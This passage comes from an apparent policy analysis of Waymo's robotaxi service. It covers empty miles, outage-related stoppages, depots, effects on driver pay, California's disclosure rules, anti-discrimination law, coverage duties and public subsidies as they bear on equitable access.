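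Jiao and colleagues mainly wanted to predict crash severity. They used a model that combines many decision trees and gives more weight to nearby crashes, with features such as shops, building sizes and bus stops. Land use was the best predictor. Crashes in residential areas tended to be more severe than those in the busy centre, which the researchers attribute to human behaviour and to streets that restrict drivers less. Counting crashes therefore makes the centre look worse than measuring harm would.

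#### Empty miles

Robotaxis also take up road space when nobody is in them. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) uses the monthly totals that Waymo must report to California's Public Utilities Commission. From August 2023 to December 2025, Waymo's cars completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles. They were empty for 46.4% of those miles, while waiting for a request or going to a pickup. The average trip therefore carried someone about 3.4 miles and required about 6.3 miles of driving.

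The passenger share was 36% in the first month and has stayed between 55% and 57% since mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8 as the fleet grew, and pickups now account for less of the driving. Miles driven while waiting for a request have shown no clear trend.

Human-driven ride-hailing also covers many miles without a passenger, more than 40% of the total by an estimate Abdelhalim cites, which is based on a researcher's own shifts driving for Uber and Lyft around Denver. At 40%, a human driver covers 67 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger, compared with 87 for Waymo overall and 75 to 82 recently. Robotaxis therefore look somewhat worse than ride-hailing and much worse than private cars, which rarely move without someone who wants to go somewhere. The comparison with ride-hailing is loose, because one driver in Denver may not be comparable to a fleet in San Francisco.

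Whether robotaxis add traffic depends on how riders would otherwise have travelled. A robotaxi trip that replaces an Uber ride changes little. One that replaces a drive in the rider's own car nearly doubles the miles driven, and one that replaces a bus ride adds all 6.3 miles.

Extra miles also reduce the safety gain. Teoh and colleagues warn that more traffic could shrink or even reverse the benefit to the public. By a rough calculation from Waymo's figures, if the California share of empty miles applied everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.25 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, 67% below the rate for ordinary cars instead of 82%. Robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased, and they currently drive fewer than two. A reversal is therefore unlikely where robotaxis replace cars, but more plausible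 where they replace buses, which have far fewer crashes per passenger.

It is less clear who lives on the streets where robotaxis drive empty, because Waymo's filings give mileage only for the whole state. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that residents of Atlanta suburbs have complained of cars gathering in their streets. Abdelhalim's totals include every empty mile but don't show which streets the cars used.

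#### Dark traffic lights and police hand signals

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. So many requests came at once that staff fell behind. Stopped Waymo cars blocked other drivers and buses at intersections, and the company suspended service.

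Human drivers also get confused when traffic lights go out, but they do so one at a time, whereas cars that run the same software and depend on the same remote staff can all stop together. Waymo's safety statistics count only crashes in which something hits the Waymo, so they would not include harm from these stoppages, such as an ambulance losing three minutes behind a stalled robotaxi.

Driverless cars can also have difficulty with police officers who direct traffic by hand. An officer's gestures override lights and lane markings, so the software has to recognise that the person is an officer, work out which vehicles the gesture is for and interpret it. If it fails, there is no driver for the officer to call out to. Police in Austin have reported cars that failed to follow such directions. Both problems can occur together during an outage, because officers often take over intersections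 when the lights fail. These problems affect whoever is using the street, whether or not they can afford a ride.

#### Depots

Robotaxi depots disturb their immediate neighbours because cars come and go all night and beep when they reverse. The best-known disputes are in places that are not especially poor. In 2024, residents of apartment buildings in San Francisco's South of Market district complained that Waymos in a nearby parking lot were honking at each other before dawn. In well-off Santa Monica, neighbours objected to noise and light from two charging lots, and Waymo and the city sued each other in late 2025.

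Waymo also has a depot in an industrial part of Bayview, one of San Francisco's poorer districts. Cheap industrial land, which is often close to low-income housing, suits a company that needs space for hundreds of cars, but a site close to customers reduces the miles cars drive empty. News reports are also a biased sample, because well-off residents are more likely to get a journalist's attention or hire a lawyer. A few known sites cannot establish a pattern. That would require listing every depot and charging lot and comparing the incomes of the surrounding census tracts with the city's.

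### Residents outside the line

People outside the service area get neither the rides nor the safer cars on their streets. This loss matters more where roads are deadlier, and in the United States road deaths fall disproportionately on poorer neighbourhoods. Residents there walk more and often live beside wide, fast roads with few safe crossings. Los Angeles's road safety programme found that about 6% of the city's streets had roughly two-thirds of pedestrian deaths and severe injuries, and many of those streets are in low-income districts.

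If robotaxis replaced 10 million miles of human driving in a hypothetical district with six injury crashes per million miles, an 82% reduction would prevent about 49 crashes. In a district with two per million miles, it would prevent about 16. A company that started in the safer, richer district would therefore prevent only about a third as many crashes.

So far, however, the safety loss from exclusion is tiny. Waymo's Los Angeles rates imply about 109 fewer injury crashes over all its driving there. In 2024 alone, human drivers in the Los Angeles area were involved in about 79,000 police-reported injury crashes on ordinary roads, according to Teoh and colleagues. Even allowing for two-car crashes being counted twice, Waymo has prevented well under 1% of a single year's total. Safety is a weak reason to complain about exclusion today, but it would become a strong one if robotaxis replaced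 a large share of driving.

The cars might also improve safety less on the most dangerous roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. That suggests Waymo did much of its driving on slow streets. Wide arterial roads in poorer districts are a harder test. Teoh and colleagues say their results may not apply to places Waymo enters later.

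Companies test autonomous cars on public streets before offering a service, so some people share the road with the cars before they can ride in them. There is little sign in federal data that this has been especially dangerous. Of the 159 crashes that the institute thought someone might have reported to police, 41 involved a car with a person behind the wheel and no remote operator. The test car hit the other vehicle in only one of those 41 crashes and may have been mainly responsible for three. Without the test cars' mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate from these counts.

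Waymo has moved from announcement to public service faster in its newer cities than it did in Los Angeles, which shortens the wait for residents who share their streets with test cars. Residents of a district where a company tests but never offers service would have the strongest complaint, since they would bear the risk of testing and get no rides.

### Workers

In August 2026 the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union told the city council that drivers had faced lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived in June 2025. According to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026), the union has no combined figures and relies on accounts and earnings screenshots that members share in a WhatsApp group. Its representative, Liza Ramsey, accepted that higher costs for fuel, insurance and maintenance could also have contributed.

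Drivers' accounts of lost earnings differ widely. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half* quotes claims that earnings fell 50% within a year. One driver told WSB-TV (2026) that earnings had fallen 40% since 2020, which was five years before Waymo came to the city.

Independent figures for Atlanta are weak evidence for the opposite. Solo, an app that gig workers use to track their income, found that average hourly earnings fell 2% nationally in 2025, from $17.41 to $17.06. Atlanta was one of three large metropolitan areas where they rose, according to The Rideshare Guy, a publication for drivers. Solo's figures combine ride-hailing and delivery, so higher pay for couriers could hide lower pay for drivers. Waymo also served the city for only half of that year.

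Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says drivers in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money" and that Uber is recruiting fewer new drivers there, partly to protect earnings. Uber has an interest in this account because it sells Waymo rides in both cities, but the explanation is plausible.

#### Pay in other robotaxi cities

The largest body of data comes from Gridwise, another app for drivers, and its results changed over time.

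| Period | Measure | Robotaxi cities | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in September 2025 | Driver earnings | San Francisco −6.9%, Austin −5.3%, Los Angeles −4.7%, Phoenix −3.8% | About +1% |
| Late 2025 | Trips per hour, change from a year earlier | −5.3%, and nearly −10% in Los Angeles | −2.6% |
| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Share of the fare that the platform keeps | −17.6% | +6.9% |
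| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Driver earnings per quarter | San Francisco +16% | Not given |

The first row comes from Ghauri (2025), *The robots arrive, and human drivers take a 6.9% pay cut*, and the second from The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. The others come from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, which compares Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with the rest of the country.

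The fall in earnings and the 16% rise in the same city can both be true because they cover different periods, and the companies' fees changed in between. A driver's income depends on pay per trip, trips per hour and hours worked. In San Francisco, the median rider price stayed at $16.95 while the median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. If drivers received the rest, their pay per trip rose from $13.85 to $15.31, or 11%. Even if trips per hour fell by 5.3%, hourly pay would still be about 5% higher. Drivers who also worked longer or collected more bonuses could have earned 16% more.

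In Los Angeles, Uber and Lyft's share fell by only 3.3%, far too little to make up for a nearly 10% drop in trips per hour. Tidmarsh (2026) reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that Gridwise found the city's drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Whether they lose income therefore seems to depend partly on how much of their fees Uber and Lyft give up to keep drivers.

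Gridwise warns that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these cities. Its data also come from people who are still driving. Suppose 1,000 drivers share 100,000 trips, and robotaxis take 10,000 of them. If 150 drivers quit, the remaining 850 have about 106 trips each instead of 100. Their average income rises even though drivers as a group have lost a tenth of their work. That average would leave out the people who quit and those who could not sign up because Uber had slowed its recruiting.

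The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) argues that many of the people at risk in London are immigrants with few comparable options. The city has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers. The argument is a prediction, since self-driving taxis reached London only in September 2026.

Robotaxis also create work. Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, describes former drivers who now clean and service the cars. Waymo argues that such jobs will multiply, but a fleet that needed one worker per car would lose much of its cost advantage. The company has also offered to set up a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. A depot job may pay steadily, but drivers who take one lose the freedom to choose their hours.

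### Do poor districts carry the risk while rich ones get the service?

Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the drivers around them, so replacing human drivers with robotaxis should make a street safer. Any risk from the cars also falls mostly in the areas they serve, because they tend to stay near customers. East Los Angeles, which had no service after the October 2026 expansion, would also have had little robotaxi traffic.

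The claim is more persuasive for poorer districts inside the service area. Their residents take fewer rides, as trip counts from San Francisco's disadvantaged communities show, but they live with the same empty cars and blocked intersections as everyone else. No one has measured whether they get more than their share of that traffic. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by small area in the data behind its crash comparison. Researchers could match those areas to census tracts and compare each income group's share of the miles with its share of the pickups. If low-income tracts had 20% of the miles and 10% of the pickups, the traffic on their streets would mainly benefit other people.

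Lost driver income may be the clearest example of people bearing the costs of a robotaxi service they cannot use. Many people who drive for Uber and Lyft live in cheaper districts and work in richer ones. A robotaxi trip in Santa Monica may take a fare from a driver who lives in a part of the San Fernando Valley without robotaxi service. Gridwise groups drivers by the city where they work, so its figures cannot show how much income particular neighbourhoods have lost.

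| Group | Benefit | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | About 80% fewer injury crashes per mile with Waymo | Higher fares than Uber or Lyft, and some danger from other drivers | Strong for Waymo's safety, weak for other operators |
| Other people inside the line | Fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other cars | Empty miles, blocked streets and noise near depots | Strong on safety and on California's total empty miles, weak on which districts bear the costs |
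| Residents outside the line | Hardly any so far | No rides, a small loss of possible safety gains, and testing in some places before service begins | Strong that they lack service, weak on how the loss of safety varies with income |
| Workers | Lower platform fees and higher bonuses for some drivers, and new depot jobs | Fewer trips per hour, and fewer openings for new drivers | Moderate on pay trends, weak on how much robotaxis caused them |

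## What can governments require or pay for?

Governments can make robotaxi companies publish where they operate, forbid them to discriminate, require them to serve certain districts, or pay for service that would otherwise lose money. California, which regulates robotaxis more closely than any other state that allows them, has relied on the first approach. Evidence on the other three comes mainly from experience with telephone, cable and broadband companies, and from a few small contracts between Waymo and public transport agencies near Phoenix.

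### Who has power over the map

In California, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) control where robotaxis may go. Cities can file comments but cannot refuse robotaxis. San Francisco challenged the commission's August 2023 approval of Waymo's service in court and lost, according to the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules Regarding Autonomous Vehicle*.

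The state can restrict where robotaxis drive as well as allow them into new areas. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban does not change the service area but makes long trips slower, especially from outer districts such as Torrance. San Diego transport officials responded by renewing their request for more local control and also cited an incident at a trolley station, according to Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*.

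Cities keep some indirect influence over robotaxis. A robotaxi company needs an airport's permission to carry passengers there, and cities or counties own most large American airports. San Francisco can therefore block robotaxi service at its airport, but not on its streets. Cities also control kerbs, decide where depots can go, and choose whom to hire for public transport.

Texas, Florida and Tennessee also bar their cities from regulating driverless cars. Eight of the 14 cities that Waymo served in September 2026 are in those states. A mayor in Houston or Nashville who wants service in a particular neighbourhood can offer Waymo money or land, but only the state can order it to operate there.

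### Disclosure

#### What California asked for in 2020

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) first allowed companies to charge for robotaxi rides in November 2020. Its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) sets four goals for the programme: to protect passengers; to spread the benefits of the technology to all of California's communities; to improve transport options, particularly for disadvantaged and low-income communities; and to cut emissions, particularly in disadvantaged communities.

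Transport agencies in San Francisco and Los Angeles had pressed for goals of this kind because they expected profit-seeking companies to neglect poorer areas. Los Angeles's transport department also suggested using fare revenue to pay for accessibility and equity programmes. The Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group, wanted the definition of accessible service to include affordable fares, cash payment and booking without a smartphone. Waymo replied that it was too early for detailed equity goals, and that letting companies charge fares would itself encourage them to expand, including into low-income areas.

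The commission sided mostly with the companies. It adopted the goals but set no targets, saying it was "too soon" to set uniform ones for companies that differed in scale and business model. Some planned general ride-hailing, and others planned shuttles for a single community. The commission also feared that accessibility requirements could delay the technology without making it more accessible. It left open the possibility of setting equity targets as the market matured.

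The commission set no targets but requires companies to report where and when each trip starts and ends, by census tract and ZIP code, so that it can see which groups have access to the service. Companies must also report miles driven, including miles without passengers, and describe their outreach to disadvantaged communities.

The companies objected that trip records could identify riders and reveal trade secrets. The commission answered that a census tract is far more general than an address, and that it already collected much of the same information from Uber and Lyft. It also rejected the argument that California's privacy laws prevented it from collecting the data.

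But it chose not to collect fares. That matters because price is the best-supported explanation for why poorer people inside the service area ride less. Researchers can learn from the filings that a low-income tract had few trips, but not what residents would have paid.

#### No coverage duty has followed

In November 2024, CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) required companies to report each crash, citation and complaint separately, with its time and location, instead of the quarterly totals they used to give. Companies must also report stoppages, meaning cars that have stopped when they should be moving. Those in the free pilot programmes must file the full reports once they provide more than 300 trips a quarter.

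The commission opened a new rulemaking on August 28, 2025 (CPUC, 2025). The draft order for it contains dozens of questions on topics such as children riding alone, shared rides, airports, remote support staff and privately owned driverless cars. None concerns a duty to serve particular places or a target for low-income riders. Staff's August 2026 approval of Waymo's larger fare area likewise depended on its passenger safety plan.

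The case for waiting has weakened since 2020. By then, companies in the pilot had driven just over 600,000 miles carrying passengers or going to pick them up, always with a test operator in the car. By June 2026, Waymo alone had driven about 149 million miles in the Bay Area and Los Angeles with no one behind the wheel. The commission's point about differing business models still holds for small shuttle operators, but a target could apply only to fleets above a certain size.

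*Regulating Robotaxis* argues that acting earlier is politically easier. About 92% of American households have a motor vehicle, so rules that burden drivers meet wider resistance than rules for a few fleet owners. That advantage fades as robotaxis become popular. The article compares this with Uber, which established itself before cities could enforce their existing rules or write new ones. A regulator that waits for the market to mature may face a company with millions of customers who oppose any change.

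#### What the public can see

CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated September 4, would make more operating limits public. The commission already publishes them for companies that charge for driverless rides. The proposal would extend this to free driverless pilots and to paid services with a person at the wheel. Each company would provide a map, a list of cities and counties, and its hours, road types, weather conditions and speed range. It would have to update these within one business day after the DMV approves a change. The commission could vote on the proposal as early as October 8.

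Waymo, Zoox, Volkswagen and Tesla argued that the DMV's existing disclosures were enough, and Tesla added that the information contained trade secrets. Cities, airports and San Francisco's taxi drivers wanted wider publication, and the city's county transportation authority asked for notice before changes took effect. The proposal is a compromise in which the public would see the basic limits but not the engineering behind them, and would learn of a pilot's changes only after the DMV had approved them.

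All of this describes where and when the cars are allowed to operate, not where customers can order one. The trip reports don't show that either, since a tract with no trips may be one that the company doesn't serve or one where nobody booked. Requiring companies to file their actual service area each quarter, with the average quoted wait in each tract, would provide this information at little cost, since Waymo already shows the boundary to its customers.

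Companies can request confidentiality, but trip locations by tract have stayed at least partly public, since Robotaxi Tracker could count the tracts in Waymo's filings. A better-documented dispute concerns the annual reports of Uber and Lyft. The commission proposed letting the companies remove exact coordinates, but not ZIP codes, from the public versions. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected that this would make the reports much less useful to the public and to local governments, and asked for census blocks. A single ZIP code can include tens of thousands of people and both rich and poor streets.

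The reports have been valuable to researchers, who used them to estimate Waymo's empty miles, but there is no sign that they have changed a service boundary. By contrast, five days after Bloomberg published maps comparing coverage by race for a national audience, Amazon promised to serve Roxbury. The commission collects data but leaves it to others to compare coverage between groups. It could publish the covered share of each income group itself every quarter, which would probably put more pressure on companies than requiring another column of data.

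### Anti-discrimination law

#### Two kinds of discrimination

**Disparate treatment** means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race. For example, a company might refuse to serve a district because its residents are Black. **Disparate impact** means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others. Amazon's apparent rule in 2016, to deliver where many Prime members lived, is an example.

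In a disparate impact case, the challenger first shows a gap between groups and connects it to a particular policy. US employment regulators treat a group's success rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. In the invented city from the first section, the service covers 45% of low-income residents and about 64% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.71. The service would fail the four-fifths test, although no court has applied that test to robotaxis. Once the challenger has shown the gap and its link to the policy, the company can defend the policy as a business necessity. The challenger can still win by showing that another policy would have served the same purpose with a smaller gap.

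#### The broadband rule

The closest thing to a federal ban on unequal coverage came from Section 60506 of the 2021 infrastructure act. Congress told the FCC to adopt rules to give people equal access to broadband, including by preventing discrimination based on income, race, ethnicity, colour, religion or national origin. Most American civil rights laws do not prohibit discrimination based on income.

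The FCC adopted its rule in 2023 by three votes to two. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule*, the rule prohibited both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A company accused of either had to prove that "genuine issues of technical or economic feasibility" justified its policy. The rule covered broadband providers, their contractors and anyone else who affected consumers' access, and violators could face fines.

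Broadband companies and their trade groups challenged the rule in court. They argued that Congress had not authorised the FCC to punish unintentional effects or to regulate businesses other than internet providers, and that the agency had shifted the burden of proof without following the required procedures. Public interest groups joined the case to defend the rule but thought it too weak, because consumers could not bring formal complaints and companies that met the non-discrimination terms of certain federal grants would be presumed to comply with the rule.

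On May 6, 2026, three judges of the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously struck down the whole rule. Until 2024, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, so the judges decided for themselves what Section 60506 meant.

They compared Section 60506 with the main federal laws on employment discrimination, age discrimination at work and fair housing, all of which the Supreme Court has read as covering disparate impact. The two employment laws forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, which describes a result rather than a motive. Section 60506 has no such phrase. The housing provision lacks it too, but there the Supreme Court relied on the wording of a related statute and on later amendments by Congress.

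The FCC made three arguments from the wording of Section 60506. It argued that an instruction to "prevent" discrimination was about results. The court replied that discrimination is itself an intentional act, so preventing it means preventing intentional acts. The FCC also relied on the instruction to "eliminate" discrimination, which the court took to mean forward-looking remedies, not fines for past conduct. Finally, the FCC pointed out that the word "opportunity" also appears in the employment laws. The court answered that the Supreme Court had not based its decisions on that word.

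The court's reading is reasonable, but it leaves the section with little effect. When the FCC adopted the rule, it had evidence of unequal access but acknowledged that it had little evidence of companies discriminating on purpose. Companies rarely avoid poor people out of hostility, so a ban that covers income but requires intent will apply to almost no one. Banning unequal effects without requiring intent also raises a serious concern, because nearly every investment decision affects some groups more than others. The judges noted the Supreme Court's warning that disparate impact law must leave room for ordinary "profit-related decisions".

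The FCC is still legally required to adopt rules under Section 60506, but the court limited them to disparate treatment, and none are currently in force. Brendan Carr, who voted against the 2023 rule as a commissioner, now chairs the agency and welcomed the decision, so a replacement is likely to be narrow and may take a long time. The parties had 45 days to ask for a rehearing and could also ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, but neither request would revive the rule unless a court suspended the decision.

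#### Why a boundary drawn by cost is hard to reach

A company that excludes District B, the quieter of the two invented districts, because it would lose $0.83 million a year there is not treating anyone differently because of race or income, even if its managers know that most of the residents are poor. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Under that standard, a company can legally accept a gap it knows about.

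Section 60506 would at least have raised one difficult question, because it covers discrimination based on income. If a phone company used a model to rank streets by median household income and built fibre on the richest streets first, that might count as treating people differently because of their income. If the model used past subscriptions instead, it could produce almost the same list without using income data, and a rule that bans only intentional discrimination would probably not apply.

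Intent to discriminate is also hard to prove. The best evidence would be two districts with similar expected profits but residents of different races, where the company served only the mostly white one. Outsiders can find districts with similar streets, density and incomes, but only the company has its profit forecasts. A court can order the company to hand them over, but only if the case gets that far.

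A disparate impact rule might not have changed District B's position either, since a loss of $0.83 million looks like a genuine economic reason, but it would have changed who had to produce the figures. Amazon called the situation in Roxbury an "anomaly" without explaining it, and under the FCC's rule that answer would not have been adequate from a broadband company.

None of this applied to robotaxis, because Section 60506 covers only broadband. California's general civil rights law for businesses is little help either. In a 1991 case about landlords who required tenants to have a minimum income, the state's Supreme Court held that the law covers only intentional discrimination and does not treat income as a protected trait. Public bus agencies have faced a stricter standard. Under federal guidance from 2012, large agencies were to check whether major service changes would burden minority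 or low-income riders more than others. In the Amazon case, the District of Columbia's attorney general avoided the limits of civil rights law by suing over what the company told its customers.

### Coverage duties

A coverage duty requires a company to serve all of an area, including the unprofitable parts. Governments have imposed such duties for a century, and the results depend heavily on whether the company has competitors.

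#### Telephones, cable and taxis

State regulators required American telephone companies to connect customers throughout their territories at approved prices. High charges for long-distance and business calls helped pay for cheap home service. The share of households with a telephone rose from about 37% in 1940 to 93% in 1980. Rising incomes explain some of the increase, but few companies would have strung wires to remote farms at ordinary prices without a subsidy.

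The system worked because the companies had monopolies. When rivals began to sell cheap long-distance calls, they threatened the profits that had supported local service, and in 1996 Congress replaced much of the hidden subsidy with an open fund. The duty to serve everyone survives in some places. In California, AT&T must still offer basic telephone service to anyone in most of its territory, and in June 2024 the CPUC refused its request to be released. The same agency found it too soon to set equity targets for robotaxis.

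Cities often put a similar duty in their cable television franchises. A 1984 federal law required them to ensure that companies did not deny service to an area because of its residents' income. Those terms are part of the reason cable is spread evenly today.

A duty to build a network can take years to work when a company resists it. Verizon's 2008 franchise in New York City required it to run fibre past every home in the city by the middle of 2014, but city auditors found in 2015 that it had not. Verizon blamed landlords who would not let it into their buildings and disputed what the contract meant. The city sued in 2017, and in 2020 Verizon agreed to reach another 500,000 households by mid-2023, starting with poorly connected districts.

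Verizon's duty to build in New York did produce results, about eight years late. When The Markup collected internet offers in 2022, almost all of Verizon's offers in the city were for fast service. Baltimore had no such contract, and Verizon built fibre in many of its suburbs but not in the city. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two cities differ in many other ways and Verizon was cutting back its expansion from 2010. A duty to build also does not make people subscribe, as the Bronx shows.

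In 2006, when phone companies wanted to sell television in competition with cable, California set a measurable test for income discrimination. A phone company with more than a million customers can show that it does not discriminate if at least 25% of the homes it can serve are low-income within three years, and at least 30% within five. The CPUC also issues these television franchises. A robotaxi target could work the same way, with a share and a date, and would not require agreement on why a boundary lies where it does. The 2006 law's weakness is that it counts availability, so a slow connection over old copper counts as much as fibre.

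Taxis are the closest case in operation, because a taxi can leave an area that needs service. Drivers of New York's yellow cabs have to take a passenger anywhere in the city, but they can choose where to look for passengers. Roughly 95% of their pickups were in the busiest part of Manhattan or at the airports. In 2013 the city created green cabs, which could pick up people on the street only in the other boroughs and northern Manhattan. By 2015 they were carrying tens of thousands of passengers a day, which showed that there had been unmet demand. Then Uber and Lyft, which had no duty to serve these neighbourhoods, spread through them and took the customers, and most of the green cabs disappeared.

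#### Does a duty delay service or raise fares?

The usual objection to requiring companies to serve unprofitable districts is that they may stay away or charge everyone more. In the invented example from the second section, a company gains $0.92 million a year in District A and loses $0.83 million in each district like B, so its gain in A would cover the loss from one such district but not two.

| Districts the company must open | Yearly result | Extra charge per trip needed to break even |
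|---|---|---|
| A only | Gain of $0.92 million | None |
| A and one like B | Gain of $0.09 million | None |
| A and two like B | Loss of $0.74 million | $0.57 |

In the second row, the residents of B get service and the company still has a small reason to enter. In the third, the company would either raise fares and lose some riders or stay out, leaving A without service too. A duty therefore helps only while profits from some districts can cover losses in the others. If better software halved the fixed cost, each district like B would make money on its own and the duty would cost the company nothing. This supports the commission's caution in 2020, when costs were high, more than it supports the lack of any date or trigger since then.

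If a second company could open only in A, it could charge less there and take the profits that paid for service in B. A duty to serve B would therefore have to apply to every operator or be replaced by an explicit subsidy, as happened with telephones. *Regulating Robotaxis* favours open entry, because economies of scale could otherwise leave one company in control of a city's transport. That is a good reason to want competition, but a city that also wants wide coverage will probably have to pay for it, because competition makes hidden cross-subsidies harder to sustain.

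A company with too few cars could satisfy a rule about which areas it must serve by adding a poor district to its map and leaving residents there to wait 25 minutes. A limit on average waits in each tract would be harder to evade, but it would cost more because cars sent to meet it could not earn fares elsewhere.

Governments could let companies either provide service or pay a fee. California already does this for wheelchair users. Uber and Lyft pay a small fee on each trip into a fund for accessible rides, and each can get some of the money back if it provides enough of these rides itself. In 2020 Cruise, then a robotaxi company, said that law was a better model than a mandate. Waymo's California service was providing rides at a rate of almost 15 million a year in late 2025, so a fee of 10 cents a trip would raise about $1.5 million a year, nearly enough to cover the yearly losses of two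 districts like B.

### Public money

#### Broadband grants and the monthly subsidy

The 2021 infrastructure act funded both main kinds of broadband subsidy. It set aside $42.45 billion for grants to build networks in places without adequate service, which increases coverage. It also gave $14.2 billion to the Affordable Connectivity Program, which increased use through a monthly discount of $30, or $75 on tribal lands.

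Before the grants could pay for construction, the federal government had to improve its map of unserved homes, and each state then had to write a plan and choose builders. By the middle of 2025, more than three years after Congress approved the money, the grants had not connected any homes. In June of that year the Commerce Department removed the preference for fibre and told states to hold another round of bidding, which made it easier for satellite and wireless companies to win. By late 2025 the states' new plans needed only about half the money, and the government had not decided what to do with the rest. The new plans cost less partly because they use cheaper technology, which may not perform as well.

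The monthly subsidy was quicker, enrolling 23 million households in about two years. Bills to extend it failed in 2024, when the money ran out.

Critics of the programme argued that much of the money went to households that already paid for broadband. The discount cost $360 a year. If half the households would have subscribed anyway, each additional subscription cost the public $720 a year, and if four-fifths would have, it cost $1,800. These shares are hypothetical, but they show why supporters and opponents could disagree about the programme's value while looking at the same enrolment figure. The money spent on existing customers still helped poor families by leaving them more to spend on other things, but it did not bring them online.

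#### Paying riders or paying for places

Governments face the same choice with robotaxis. A discount for low-income riders would address price, which is probably the larger barrier inside the service area, but it would not help someone in East Los Angeles, who cannot order a ride at any fare. Paying the company to serve a district would give residents access, but at $20 a trip many of them would not use it.

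The costs differ too. Paying for District B's losses takes about $0.83 million a year, or $2.85 a trip. If the city instead gave everyone in B $10 off each ride, and they rode slightly more than the district needs to break even, they would take about 0.035 trips per resident a day, or 511,000 a year, and the discounts would cost $5.1 million. The discounts would cost six times as much, but they would also halve a $20 fare, and limiting them to low-income residents would reduce the cost.

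*Regulating Robotaxis* supports well-designed subsidies for people with low incomes but is sceptical of subsidies for places, because cheap rides to distant suburbs could encourage sprawl. That worry is reasonable for a new housing estate 40 miles from the centre, but much less so for Boyle Heights, which is dense, close to downtown and already built. A city could avoid most of the problem by restricting place subsidies to districts above a certain density.

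The article also proposes that fares be transparent and the same for every rider. A public discount can fit that rule if the government pays the difference and the company charges everyone the same. Without such a rule, a company could raise its fares for voucher holders and keep part of the subsidy.

#### Phoenix and thin bus routes

In 2018, Waymo began working with Valley Metro, the Phoenix area's public transport agency. Its cars first took the agency's staff to and from public transport. From 2019 they also carried people in RideChoice, an existing programme of subsidised trips for older and disabled residents, until the pandemic stopped the trial in March 2020. Later that year, Waymo told California's regulators that the partnership was evidence it could help groups that public transport served badly.

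The trial showed that an agency can add robotaxis to an existing subsidy without a new law or a new app for every rider. It could not show whether robotaxis save an agency money, because it was small and the cars generally carried a Waymo employee. In 2025 Chandler, a suburb in the same region, added Waymo's cars to Chandler Flex, its on-demand public service, which costs most passengers $2 a ride.

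Agencies elsewhere are cutting routes with few riders, and proposals in 2026 would use autonomous vehicles to fill the gaps. If a bus costs $160 an hour to run and carries eight passengers an hour, each passenger costs $20, about the same as an average Waymo fare in San Francisco in early 2026. At four passengers an hour, the cost rises to $40 each and a subsidised robotaxi is cheaper, but at 20 it falls to $8 and the bus is much cheaper. *Regulating Robotaxis* likewise concludes that cities should replace low-traffic routes and concentrate their money on busy ones.

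The saving could shrink quickly if the new service were popular. A bus costs no more to run with 16 passengers than with eight, but 16 robotaxi trips cost twice as much as eight. An agency would then have to limit rides, raise the fare or find more money.

Riders could also lose protections, because public transport has stricter accessibility requirements than private cars. A disabled passenger who depended on a ramp could be worse off after the bus had gone. Once an agency has sold its buses, it has little bargaining power if the only robotaxi company in the area raises its price or moves its cars to another city. A contract could require the company to give notice before withdrawing, provide a minimum number of accessible vehicles and keep waits below a set maximum.

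Such contracts let public bodies influence service even if they cannot set companies' service areas. A state could allow transport agencies to hire only companies that already provide a significant share of their service in disadvantaged communities, which would give companies a commercial reason to open there before bidding. The condition would have little effect on a company that did not want the contracts, and in 2026 a company selling half a million rides a week might not need them.
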